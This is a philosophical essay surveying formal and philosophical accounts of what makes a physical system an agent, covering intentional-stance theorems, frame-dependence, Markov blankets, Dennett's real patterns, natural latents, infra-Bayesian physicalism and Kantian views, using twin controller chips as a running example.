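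McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, ignoring what is inside it. They then look for an imaginary environment and a goal for which this behaviour would be optimal, where the goal is always to bring about some event at least once. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also show that a behaviour is the *only* optimal one for some environment and goal if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never involves chance.

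*Formalising the intentional stance 2*, a companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), proves that every deterministic behaviour qualifies. The proof uses an environment that tests whether a system behaves in a particular way. As long as the system does, it has a 3/4 chance of success at each step. After a wrong move, it can no longer succeed. A system that always behaves as required will eventually succeed with probability 1, while one that makes its first wrong move on the third step has a probability of only 1 − (1/4)³, or about 98%. The required behaviour is therefore the only optimal one.

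This applies to a rock as much as to a person, because a rock behaves optimally for the goal of lying still. McGregor and colleagues describe their result as a kind of no-go theorem for methods like the one Orseau and colleagues use, since no kind of behaviour is unique to agents. I think the result weakens those methods less than this suggests. A goal that specifies an entire behaviour usually takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so Orseau and colleagues' method wouldn't give a rock high odds of being an agent. But this answer relies on a measure of simplicity, which depends on the language used to describe goals and behaviour.

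McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't yet identify which interpretations are better or more natural. They suspect the answer involves limits on a system's abilities, since these can change which behaviour is best. For example, in a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to turn off a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Her single best policy is therefore to toss a coin at each exit, which she would never need to do if she could remember.

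The beliefs that fit a system's behaviour can also differ from those its evidence supports. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once. There is a 90% chance that it has just succeeded and moved to place X, and a 10% chance that it has failed and moved to place Y, but it can't tell which. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. The system should choose B, because if it is in X it already has what it wanted. McGregor and colleagues show that we can interpret such a system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided it always assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. We would then say the system is certain that it is in Y, even though it is probably in X.

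Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, show that any system that keeps things within certain limits can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. There must then be a set R of combined states (x, y), where x is a state of the thermostat and y a state of the room, such that the temperature is within the limits and the next combined state is always in R as well. When the thermostat is in state x, we interpret it as believing that the room is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

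ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

These beliefs stay consistent because the next state of the room is always one that R pairs with the next state of the thermostat. The theorem also covers a doorstop that keeps a door open. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but don't think we have to take the interpretation seriously. By contrast, they expect the interpretation of a detective to reflect what the detective really knows, because a detective's beliefs change with every clue.

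### The same score for both twins

Orseau and colleagues calculate their probability from a system's inputs, its outputs and the weights that the observer has chosen. The twins respond in the same way to the same inputs, so an observer who uses the same weights for both must give them the same probability. (If the chips' circuits involved chance, one might happen to steer differently on a few runs and get a different score. That would be luck, because both chips would have the same odds of getting each score.)

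Duplicates that receive different inputs can get different scores. Suppose we use the original two goals and observe the first chip only with the lamp on, but the second with the lamp both on and off. Two of the four rules and one of the two goals fit what we have seen of the first chip, so the odds that it is an agent are even. For the second chip, the odds are 2 to 1. The scores differ only because we know more about the second chip, and they would match if we tested both in the same way.

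Biehl and Virgo's test depends only on the machine, so any interpretation that fits one of two physically identical machines also fits the other. They propose using the word "agent" for a system together with an interpretation, so a single chip can be part of several agents, including one that wants to reach the charging point and one that wants to avoid it.

The twins' different origins could still affect which interpretation we choose. In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a designer's intentions or evolution favour one interpretation over another. Engineers rewarded the trained chip for reaching the charging point, which is a reason to say it wants to get there. Nothing about how the chance chip formed favours that interpretation over the opposite one.

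## Whether the verdict depends on a choice of frame

We have to choose more than an interpretation before deciding whether something is an agent. Abel and colleagues argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame, which is a set of four choices: where the system's boundary is, which variables to use when looking for the source of its actions, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. These choices correspond to the four conditions for agency that they adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues.

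### Four choices about a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when a room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends as it cools until it closes a switch.

We can draw the boundary around the box on the wall or around the box and the heater together. Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not be part of the person. They also rely on a 2019 result by Nan Jiang, who showed that where we draw the boundary of a program that learns by reward can affect important quantities, including which policy is best. The boundary could enclose the program's whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network.

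Whether an action starts inside or outside a system can also depend on how we describe the system. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. For the thermostat, if we look only at the box and include the strip among our variables, cold air bends the strip, which closes the switch, so the action seems to start outside. If we include the heater and leave out the strip, the heat comes from inside the system. Abel and colleagues support this part of their argument with Kenton and colleagues' remark that discovering an agent is relative to "a choice of variables". But Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt, not where its actions start, so their remark supports the claim about adapting at least as well.

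Goals are even easier to attribute. Abel and colleagues point out that we could say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An earlier result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng showed around 2000 that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. Researchers therefore need an extra principle, such as preferring simple goals, to rule out such explanations.

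On adaptivity, Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They draw on a theorem from their earlier work to argue that whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we consider meaningful. The thermostat changes only its output.

Two frames can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same thermostat:

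| Choice | Strict frame | Generous frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall | The box and the heater |
| Source of action | Outside, because cold air bends the strip | Inside, because the heater supplies the heat |
| Goal | Counts only if the system would change its rule to reach it | Counts if it helps predict what the system does |
| Adapting | The rule must change | The output must change |
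| Verdict | Not an agent | Agent |

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They don't give a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof that agency depends on one, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One option they mention, following Dennett, is to choose whichever frame best predicts or explains what the system does.

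### Whether the choices are arbitrary

Having to make these choices doesn't mean that they are arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues also say they are. Kagan and colleagues, for example, tested whether an electrical component's sensitivity changes over time by estimating it separately in many short stretches of data, and they had to choose how long the stretches should be. If the stretches are too short, the estimates are unreliable, and if they are too long, real changes average out. The slowest part of the input signal took 10 seconds to complete a cycle, so they used stretches of 4 seconds. Stretches of 5 seconds might also have worked, but a millisecond would have been too short to give reliable estimates.

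The boundary is a special case, because moving it changes which system we are talking about. A traveller weighs more with a suitcase than without one, but this doesn't make weight relative to a frame, because the traveller and the traveller with a suitcase are two different things to weigh. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone, because the other three conditions also require choices.

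Some of those choices, however, only settle what a word means. "Adaptive" can mean that a system's output changes or that its rule changes, and the thermostat is adaptive only in the first sense. That ambiguity alone doesn't make adaptivity frame-dependent, just as the two meanings of "bank" don't make it frame-dependent whether a river has a bank. Abel and colleagues expect agency to depend on a frame however we define it, but I don't think their argument about adaptivity shows this, because much of it depends on leaving the definition open. Still, a definition wouldn't remove every choice. Even if adapting means changing one's rule, we may still have to decide what belongs to the rule and what belongs to the system's state, as with the adaptive memristor.

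The result about zero rewards shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's goal. There could still be a fact about the goal, just as a set of footprints might fit two people when only one of them was there. Changing the system's environment can rule out some goals, but never the zero reward, because a system that cares about nothing could do anything in any environment. The zero reward therefore predicts nothing, which is a good reason to reject it when another goal makes accurate predictions. People could accept this reason whether they think goals are real or only useful descriptions.

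### The comparison with velocity

Depending on a frame doesn't stop something from being objective. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30 metres per second. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and neither number is a matter of opinion. At everyday speeds, a simple rule connects them:

v_ground = v_train + u

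Here u is the train's velocity relative to the ground. Some quantities are the same in both frames. If another passenger is sitting down, the two passengers' velocities differ by 1 metre per second whether we measure from the train or from the ground.

Abel and colleagues don't offer a comparable rule for agency, and no rule could derive a system's verdict in one frame from its verdict in another alone. Suppose a second thermostat has jammed and sends "off" at every temperature. If adapting means changing its rule, neither thermostat adapts, but if it means changing its output, only the working one does. Their verdicts match in the first frame and differ in the second, whereas two passengers with the same velocity in one frame have the same velocity in every frame.

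If a system meets a strict frame's standard, we can sometimes infer that it also meets a generous frame's standard. For example, if experience changes a system's rule in a way that affects its output, the system meets both standards for adapting. But if we know only that a system meets the generous standard, we have to examine it again to see whether it meets the strict one.

Once we fix the boundary, how a thermostat responds to each sequence of temperatures doesn't depend on what we call adapting. Two people who know all these responses should agree on whether it adapts by either standard. Verdicts about agency are therefore objective in the sense that a system and a precise frame together determine the answer. But what stays the same across frames is the system's pattern of responses, which we could describe completely without the word "agent".

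### What this means for duplicates

If agency depends on a frame, "this chip is an agent" is incomplete in the same way as "this town is north". Agency is then a relation between a system x and a frame F, which we can write as Agent(x, F). Suppose that x and y are physical duplicates, and that F takes account only of a system's microstate and the laws it follows. Then

Agent(x, F) if and only if Agent(y, F)

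because everything that F takes account of is the same in both. Local supervenience therefore holds within every frame of this kind.

Judging the two chips in different frames cannot show that they differ in agency. We could call the trained chip an agent in a generous frame and the chance chip a non-agent in a strict one, but the trained chip would also be a non-agent in the strict frame, so by the same method it would differ from itself.

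To separate the twin controllers within a single frame, the frame has to take account of something other than their present make-up. In matching corridors, that means their past:

| What the frame requires | Trained chip | Chance chip |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that predicts what the chip does now | Yes | Yes |
| A goal whose achievement shaped the chip's settings | Yes | No |
| A rule that will change from now on | No | No |
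| A rule that has ever changed in response to results | Yes | No |

The twins get different verdicts in the second and fourth rows. They would also get different verdicts if the boundary included each chip's creation process, but those larger systems aren't duplicates. Tracing the source of each chip's actions back to before the engineers froze the settings would separate the twins too, because the trained chip's own steering helped produce its rule.

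All these differences between the twins are real, and nobody disputes that rewards changed the trained chip and not the chance chip. The dispute is about whether this matters for agency, and Dretske and Butlin gave reasons for thinking it does. Calling agency frame-dependent turns their dispute with people who look only at the present into a dispute about which frame to use. That would resolve it only if the choice of frame were arbitrary.

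### Agency as a property of perspective

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the choice of frame, it is "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not objective.

This argument confuses depending on a frame with depending on someone's point of view. A frame is a set of criteria, and a system can meet them whether or not anyone is looking. The passenger would be moving at 31 metres per second relative to the ground even if nobody were observing. Kagan and colleagues are right that, on Abel and colleagues' view, a system is an agent or a non-agent only relative to a frame. But relations can be objective, as being someone's sister is.

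The objection is stronger against the claim that frames are arbitrary. If no frame is better than any other, someone who calls a rock an agent has only chosen an unusual frame, and we can't say they are mistaken. Abel and colleagues would need a principle for choosing frames to avoid this, and they admit they don't have one yet.

Kagan and colleagues also rely on choices. They acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system operates inside another. We therefore still have to decide whether the candidate for agency is a brain region or the whole animal. They could fairly reply that the choice of 4-second stretches of data affects only how we measure agency, as a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit affects only how we write down a temperature. That reply is less convincing for the boundary, because a part can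 fail their condition while the whole meets it.

### Markov blankets

Some supporters of the free energy principle think that physics determines where a system's boundary is, which would leave us one choice fewer to make. According to this theory, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, living things maintain themselves by minimising free energy, a quantity that sets an upper limit on how surprising their observations are. The theory's supporters describe a boundary as a Markov blanket, an idea that Judea Pearl introduced in statistics in the 1980s.

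Let z stand for what is inside a system, s for what is outside, and b for what is in between. The variables in b are a Markov blanket if

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

Once we know the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside, or vice versa.

Suppose the lamp in the corridor gives the correct direction 90% of the time, and the charging point is equally likely to be at either end. If we learn only that the chip's internal state is "right", the probability that the charging point is on the right rises from 50% to 90%. But if we already know that the lamp is on, the probability is 90% whether or not we also learn the chip's state. The lamp is therefore part of the blanket around the chip's state.

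In a network of causes, the blanket around a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because the variable can be evidence about them once we know the effect they share. For example, if we see the wheels turn left and then learn that the chip's state is "right", we can infer that something else turned them, such as a person's hand. The chip's blanket therefore has to include the hand as well as the lamp and the wheels.

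*Answering Schrödinger's question*, a paper on the free energy principle, divides a Markov blanket into sensory states, which the inside can't influence, and active states, which the outside can't influence. It claims that this gives "a well-defined (statistical) separation" between any system and its surroundings. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that every living system has a Markov blanket.

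### Blankets in the model and blankets in the world

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that these claims rest on confusing a model with the system it describes. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its environment. We can use a Pearl blanket only to work out which variables we can ignore when estimating another. Treating it as a real boundary requires assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

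Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in a patient's spine can fire because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer or because the brain sends a command to kick. If we treat the command as the internal state, the hammer becomes part of its blanket, just as the stranger's hand became part of the chip's. But the hammer isn't part of the patient's boundary in any ordinary sense.

Bruineberg and colleagues also examine a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift through a "primordial soup" and form a clump. Friston recorded which particles affected which others, took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and traced their blanket. The result looked like a cell with a membrane. But the method counted only electrochemical influences and ignored the mechanical forces that the particles also exerted on each other. Friston also had to choose the internal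 particles before the method could find a blanket, and a different choice would generally have produced a different blanket.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), accepts that paper's distinction as helpful but treats the two readings as ends of a continuum. It points out that the extra assumptions are often part of the explanation itself. That seems right, since scientists often have good reasons for thinking that a useful model describes something real. But those reasons have to come from how well the model explains the system, not from the definition of a Markov blanket.

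A physical barrier doesn't guarantee a statistical one either. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that a blanket arises whenever the inside and the outside have no direct connection. Even if they interact only through a boundary, both can still reflect the boundary's earlier states, so they may remain correlated even when its present state is known.

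### Detecting blankets in raw data

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) deal with this problem by using the boundary's whole path through time. They also try to find boundaries without specifying in advance what is inside. Ramstead is a prominent defender of the free energy principle, but he and Beck agree that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object, because every microscopic element has one at every moment. They therefore favor the boundaries that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

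Their algorithm labels each element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary, or in the environment. It alternates between estimating the labels and estimating large-scale variables that describe each part, and learns the laws governing those variables as it goes. The labels can change over time, so an object can move or replace its matter, as a flame does. An element can't go from the inside to the environment without first being part of the boundary.

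Beck and Ramstead tested it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end knocks out the ball at the other. An older method based on the forces between the balls always picked out one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often found one of two solutions:

| | Object | Environment | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | The moving balls, on either side | The nearly still balls | Balls that are briefly in a collision |
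| Second most common | The moving balls on one side | The moving balls on the other side | The still balls |

Both are sensible ways to see the toy, and Beck and Ramstead count it as a success that they match human intuitions. But we can't tell from the toy's motion which balls are "the object". The algorithm did better with a burning fuse. It sometimes labelled the burnt part as the object, but the solutions that picked out the flame scored much higher.

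The algorithm also needs a lot of input. For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead gave it the temperature and the amounts of fuel and oxidiser at each point. They also specified the general form of the laws and how many variables could describe each part. In a simulation of a cell-like clump of particles, they allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm used five. Four of these were a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. So the algorithm treated earlier and later stages of the same part as different objects, where a biologist might count one membrane that had changed.

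Preferring simpler descriptions narrows down the possible boundaries, but how simple a description is can depend on the language we use. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help us predict and summarise what a system does, not that their labels have any "metaphysical significance". Their method gives us a principled reason to prefer some boundaries over others, but someone still has to decide what to measure and what kind of model to fit.

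It also doesn't identify which objects are agents, since a flame has a boundary too. Beck and Ramstead sort objects into types by how their boundaries behave over time, regardless of what is inside. The twins belong to the same type when their corridors match, and so would a lookup table that always steered as they do. But an object's type also depends on its environment, so moving one twin to a different corridor could change its type without changing its chip.

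## Classifying agents without presupposing an agent who classifies

If someone has to choose a frame before anything counts as an agent, that someone is presumably an agent too. The person who asked on LessWrong how to construct an agent out of quarks had a similar worry. Reductionists usually say that an agent is an abstraction, a simplified description that leaves out most of the physical detail. But descriptions are normally for somebody, and if that somebody has to be an agent, the explanation is circular.

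Rocks and Homer's *Odyssey* are also abstractions, so the same question arises for them. It is less of a problem there, because we can say that people find it useful to group certain atoms together as a rock, and people aren't rocks. Explaining agents this way would be circular, because the people doing the grouping are themselves agents.

The researcher Jessica Taylor has raised two related puzzles for physicalists. One is that we believe physics because it predicts the results of experiments, but only someone who can run experiments and see the results has this reason. Physicalists therefore need observers, but the equations of physics contain no term for them. If a physicalist says that an observation is a certain event in the brain, Taylor asks why that event counts as evidence. Appealing to physics to answer this would be circular.

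Her other puzzle is about functions. A hammer is something you can swing to hit things hard, whatever it is made of, so whether an object is a hammer depends on who might swing it. Many philosophers also define minds by what they do, such as observing and planning, and Taylor asks who is using a mind for these things. If the user is another agent, the definition again presupposes an agent. If there is no user, she thinks we need purposes that exist independently of any observer, which physics doesn't supply. She concludes only that these puzzles are hard for physicalism, not that it is false.

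The puzzle about functions depends partly on what "function" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that, for functionalists, a mental state's type depends on its role in a system. A heart valve plays a role of this kind by stopping blood from flowing backwards, and it doesn't need a user to do so. Taylor could reply that the valve also makes a noise, and that we have to decide which of its effects make up its role. Natural selection might settle that without a user, as Millikan proposes, or self-maintenance might, as Barandiaran and colleagues propose.

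The puzzle about evidence doesn't show that physical facts depend on observers. Our evidence about dinosaurs depends on palaeontologists, but dinosaurs existed before there were any. Physicalists still have to explain which physical systems are observers, though, and that requires a way of classifying systems.

### Three questions about a rule

The worry about circularity runs together three questions:

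1. Is there a rule that assigns "agent" or "not agent" to physical states?
2. Could a mindless device apply it?
3. What makes that rule the right one?

The Game of Life helps to separate them. Each cell of its grid has eight neighbours. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it is off.

A three-by-three patch of cells has 2⁹ = 512 possible states. A rule that labels each state "yes" or "no" is a list of 512 answers, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, such rules. They exist in the same sense as the digits of π, which were fixed before anyone calculated them. The same is true for larger grids, so rules from physical states to "agent" or "not agent" certainly exist, and there are far too many of them.

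A device can also apply such a rule without wanting or understanding anything. A fixed program could find gliders by comparing every patch of the grid with a stored list of shapes and printing 1 whenever it finds a match. A test for agency could likewise refer only to cells. The program could switch a few cells near a cluster, run the grid forward, and check whether the cluster still ends up in the same place.

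The program we write could also arise without a programmer. Large enough patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so one region of a grid could scan another. If the starting cells were random, this scanner could form by luck, as the chance chip did, and it would produce the same results as our program.

The scanner can even take account of history. A two-by-two block of cells never changes if nothing disturbs it, because each of its cells has three neighbours that are on. Three cells in an L shape turn into the same block at the next step. So two identical blocks can have different pasts, like the twin controllers. A program can label them differently only if it has a record of earlier steps, but it doesn't have to be an agent to do so.

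The difficulty is explaining what makes a rule the right one. Nothing in the grid connects the scanner's 1 with the word "agent", and almost all possible rules sort patches in ways nobody would care about. Taylor's discussion of water suggests where to start. People could point to water before they had a chemical definition of it. Chemists could later judge that H₂O was the right definition because it fitted what people had been pointing to. We can similarly check a rule for agents against people and rocks, which we already know how to classify. But this doesn't settle disputed cases such as the twins, and it would be better if our reason for choosing a rule didn't come only from our habits.

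### Patterns that are there to be found

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is real. It presents six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots to form black bars, with different amounts of random noise.

The simplest way to send someone a picture made of 900 black and white dots is a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. If most of the dots form bars, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

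Suppose that noise reverses the colour of a proportion q of the dots. Identifying an exception by its position takes about 10 bits. A better code treats all the exceptions together and needs, on average, about

900 × [ −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) ] bits

The cost of the exceptions is then as follows:

| Reversed dots | Listing them one by one | Using the better code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 90 bits | 73 bits |
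| 90 (10%) | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

If a quarter of the dots are reversed, a better code than listing the exceptions one by one saves 170 bits, minus the few needed to describe the bars. So the pattern is real, even if someone who only knows how to list exceptions never discovers it and thinks the bars save nothing. If half of the dots are reversed, the bars can't be distinguished from noise, and describing them saves no bits.

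Dennett then imagines a huge pattern in the Game of Life that works as a computer and plays chess against itself. We could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking which move would be best for White. The second method would be far shorter even if nobody ever looked at the grid.

The length of a description depends on the language, as it did for Orseau and colleagues, but this matters less here because the saving can be enormous. If switching languages changes the length by a few thousand bits, that could easily cancel a small saving but not one of trillions of bits.

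The twins' pattern is small, but the saving from using it grows with the data. If we record the lamp and the steering for 1,000 runs, the bit map takes 2,000 bits. Once we state the chip's rule, we need to send only the 1,000 lamp signals. The saving is the same for both chips, and about the same whether we state the rule as "right when the lamp is on" or as "towards the charging point, which the lamp indicates". Compression shows that the steering has a pattern, but we can't use it to choose between these two descriptions.

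Dennett accepts that several patterns can be real at once. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no basis for saying that one is right and the other wrong. Which pattern is better depends on how much errors cost and how much time the bettor has to calculate.

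Dennett also says that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. A compression program can recognise patterns without being an agent, so this link doesn't bring back the circularity. The circularity is harder to avoid when we choose between real patterns, because errors and calculation are drawbacks only for something with interests, and anything with interests is at least close to being an agent.

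### Variables that different modellers would share

We would have a better reason to prefer certain abstractions if everyone who predicted the world accurately needed them. John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed this idea mathematically. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two modellers who make the same predictions about some data but explain it with different latent variables, which are quantities that don't appear in the data. They study when one modeller's variable is certain to be a function of the other's.

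Suppose the data have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, which in their exact form are:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂), for some functions f and g

Mediation means that the two parts of the data are independent given Λ, just as inside and outside are independent given a Markov blanket. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. The standard example is a gas in equilibrium, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Both regions have the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in the other. Temperature is therefore a natural latent.

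Redundancy can fail when each batch of data is too small. If a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and we toss it in two batches of 1,000, either batch alone will almost certainly reveal the coin's bias, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent. But if each batch is a single toss, neither is enough to identify the bias, because one head makes the two-thirds bias only twice as likely as the one-third bias.

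Suppose Λ is natural and a second modeller, who makes the same predictions, uses any latent variable M that meets the mediation condition. Then, by the theorem, Λ is a function of M. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. If Λ could still vary given M, we could learn its value from X₁, and so learn something about X₂, because X₂ also determines Λ. That contradicts their independence, so M must determine Λ.

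As a comment on *Natural Latents* points out, it matters that the guarantee covers every possible second modeller. One could use X₁ as the latent variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The guarantee then requires X₁ to determine Λ. Another could use X₂, so X₂ must also determine Λ. Redundancy is therefore necessary. *Natural Latents* also shows that if the conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee.

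Suppose we apply this to a chip in the corridor without knowing which of the four possible rules it follows, and we record two long batches of runs with random lamp signals. We can work out the rule from either batch, and once we know the rule, the batches are independent. So for both twins, the chip's rule is a natural latent, and anyone who models the batches in the required way must have a variable that determines the rule.

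The theorem is about modellers, but its conditions involve only data and probabilities, and a program that fits models to data would count as a modeller. The theorem therefore helps explain what favours one abstraction over another without assuming that there are agents. But both modellers have to divide the data into the same parts. Temperature wouldn't be a natural latent if the parts were single molecules, because you can't work out the temperature from one molecule's speed.

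The theorem also doesn't determine what goal a chip has, because the same rule still fits opposite goals. Two modellers could agree completely about a chip's rule but disagree about whether to call the chip an agent.

### Programs that the universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel start with an agent and ask how it could describe the universe without giving itself a special place. The usual theory of ideal agents divides the world into an agent and an environment that sends the agent observations. To connect physics with those observations, the agent needs "bridge rules", which specify where it is and which physical events count as its observations.

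Bridge rules make every hypothesis more complicated and cause strange mistakes. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. This is nothing special in physics, but "all my pixels are black" is a very simple event from the robot's point of view, so the robot may take seriously the idea that the world will work differently from now on.

Kosoy and Appel's alternative works roughly as follows:

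1. A hypothesis describes the physical universe together with the outputs of computer programs. It doesn't say where the agent is.
2. For each program, we ask whether the physical universe would be different if the program's output were different. If so, the universe is running the program.
3. The agent finds itself by checking where the universe runs the agent's own source code.
4. Other agents are programs that the universe runs and that score highly on a measure called g.

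In step 2, the answer can be a matter of degree. Suppose a light is on with probability 0.9 if a program's output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. If we know nothing else about the output, the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3.

Kosoy and Appel's method gives only an upper limit because we can never rule out that a program is running. A closer look at the universe might reveal some tiny feature that depends on the program. The method can therefore show that the universe is running a certain agent, but not that a rock isn't running one.

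The measure g compares a program's policy with policies chosen at random from some baseline:

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well)

Each twin follows one of four possible rules for steering in response to the lamp. If the baseline makes the rules equally likely and the goal is to reach the charging point, the twins' rule does better than the other three, so g is log₂4, or 2 bits. If the goal is to avoid the charging point, every rule does at least as well as theirs, so g is 0. The score depends on the baseline, the goal and prior beliefs about the universe, so it still requires a choice of frame. But the twins run the same program, so they must get the same score. If agents are programs, it is more natural to call the twins two copies of one very simple agent than two different agents.

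This comes close to treating agents like rocks, as things we can find in a universe described without mentioning them. But Kosoy says it doesn't eliminate agency, because every hypothesis is some agent's hypothesis. She treats this "viewpoint agent" as fundamental.

The definition of running a program depends on what someone doesn't know. To ask whether the universe would be different if a program's output were different, we have to leave the output open. Kosoy says that without this kind of uncertainty, which doesn't assign exact odds to the outputs, the method would count almost every program as running all the time. We therefore can't remove the viewpoint by replacing the agent's beliefs with a complete description of the facts. This is a stronger reason to treat the agent as fundamental than the fact that the theory is somebody's theory, which is true of every theory in physics and leads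 nobody to conclude that physicists are fundamental.

Kosoy still expects different agents to agree about which programs are running. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, any claim about a program in an agent's hypothesis counts as a fact that the physical universe reveals, which makes such facts look subjective. But the agent is part of the universe, so when it learns something about a program, that knowledge becomes a physical fact about the agent. A second agent who knows that the first is rational should then accept what the first has learned. Kosoy and Appel say only that the facts are "possibly" objective in some sense, and they leave proving that agents would agree as an open problem.

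Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later and said she had made little progress on its open problems, though it was still her best guess. She also conjectured that sufficiently advanced minds converge on the type of mind it describes. If they do, that would be another reason to expect them to agree, but agreement wouldn't by itself make them right.

She considers the strongest objection to be the theory's "monotonicity principle", under which running more programs can never make things worse according to the goals that the theory allows. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome and means that extra copies of itself can never do harm. Many people would prefer an empty world to one full of suffering, so the theory can't represent their goals as they stand. This is a serious problem for using g to find agents, because the principle rules out goals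 that some agents seem to have.

### Agency as a demand of reason

Kosoy still starts from one agent and tries to derive the others, while a view inspired by Immanuel Kant starts from reason itself. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* connects this Kantian tradition with Dennett. It argues that people learn about the world by extracting real patterns from sensory data, and that this suggests a Kantian view of how mind and world are related.

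Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, apply Kant's ideas directly to agency in living things. They ask whether agency is part of the objective world, and whether biology could do without it:

| | Biology could do without agency | Biology needs agency |
|---|---|---|
| Agency is part of the objective world | Possible, but Ockham's razor tells against it | Neo-Aristotelian view |
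| Agency is not part of the objective world | Neo-Fisherian view | Kantian view |

On the Neo-Fisherian view, saying that a stag fights in order to mate is shorthand for an explanation by natural selection. Neo-Aristotelians think that the purpose is an objective feature of the stag. Desmond and Huneman defend the Kantian view, on which rational beings can't understand the stag without attributing a purpose to it, even though that purpose isn't part of the objective world.

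The argument uses Kant's example of a regular hexagon in the sand. The laws of nature allow wind and water to make all sorts of shapes, without favouring this one. We can understand why it is there only by supposing that the idea of a hexagon guided whoever drew it. In the same way, the laws of nature don't explain why a bird's hollow bones, wings and tail fit together so well, so we have to think of them as parts of an animal that flies.

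For Kant, this thought is a "regulative" principle, one that guides our investigation without describing an objective feature of nature. Desmond and Huneman say we would need it even if we were as powerful as the largest supercomputer. A complete account of the bird's molecules might let us predict its behaviour better, but it wouldn't give a rational being understanding.

For Desmond and Huneman, agency is an abstraction for any being with finite reason, and since we are such beings, we can't avoid using it. But they take it for granted that we are rational agents. If agency isn't part of the objective world, it is unclear what makes us rational agents, unless another rational being has to classify us as such in turn.

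The hexagon is also weaker evidence than it seems. Desmond and Huneman say that mechanical laws have zero probability of producing a perfectly regular hexagon, but the same is true of any other exact shape. We notice the regular one because it is easy to describe. Laws of nature can also make hexagons likely, as they do in snowflakes, without anyone having the idea of one. The chance chip shows that even a very well-organised object can arise without a guiding idea. A Kantian can accept this, because a regulative principle concerns how we understand a thing, not how it arose.

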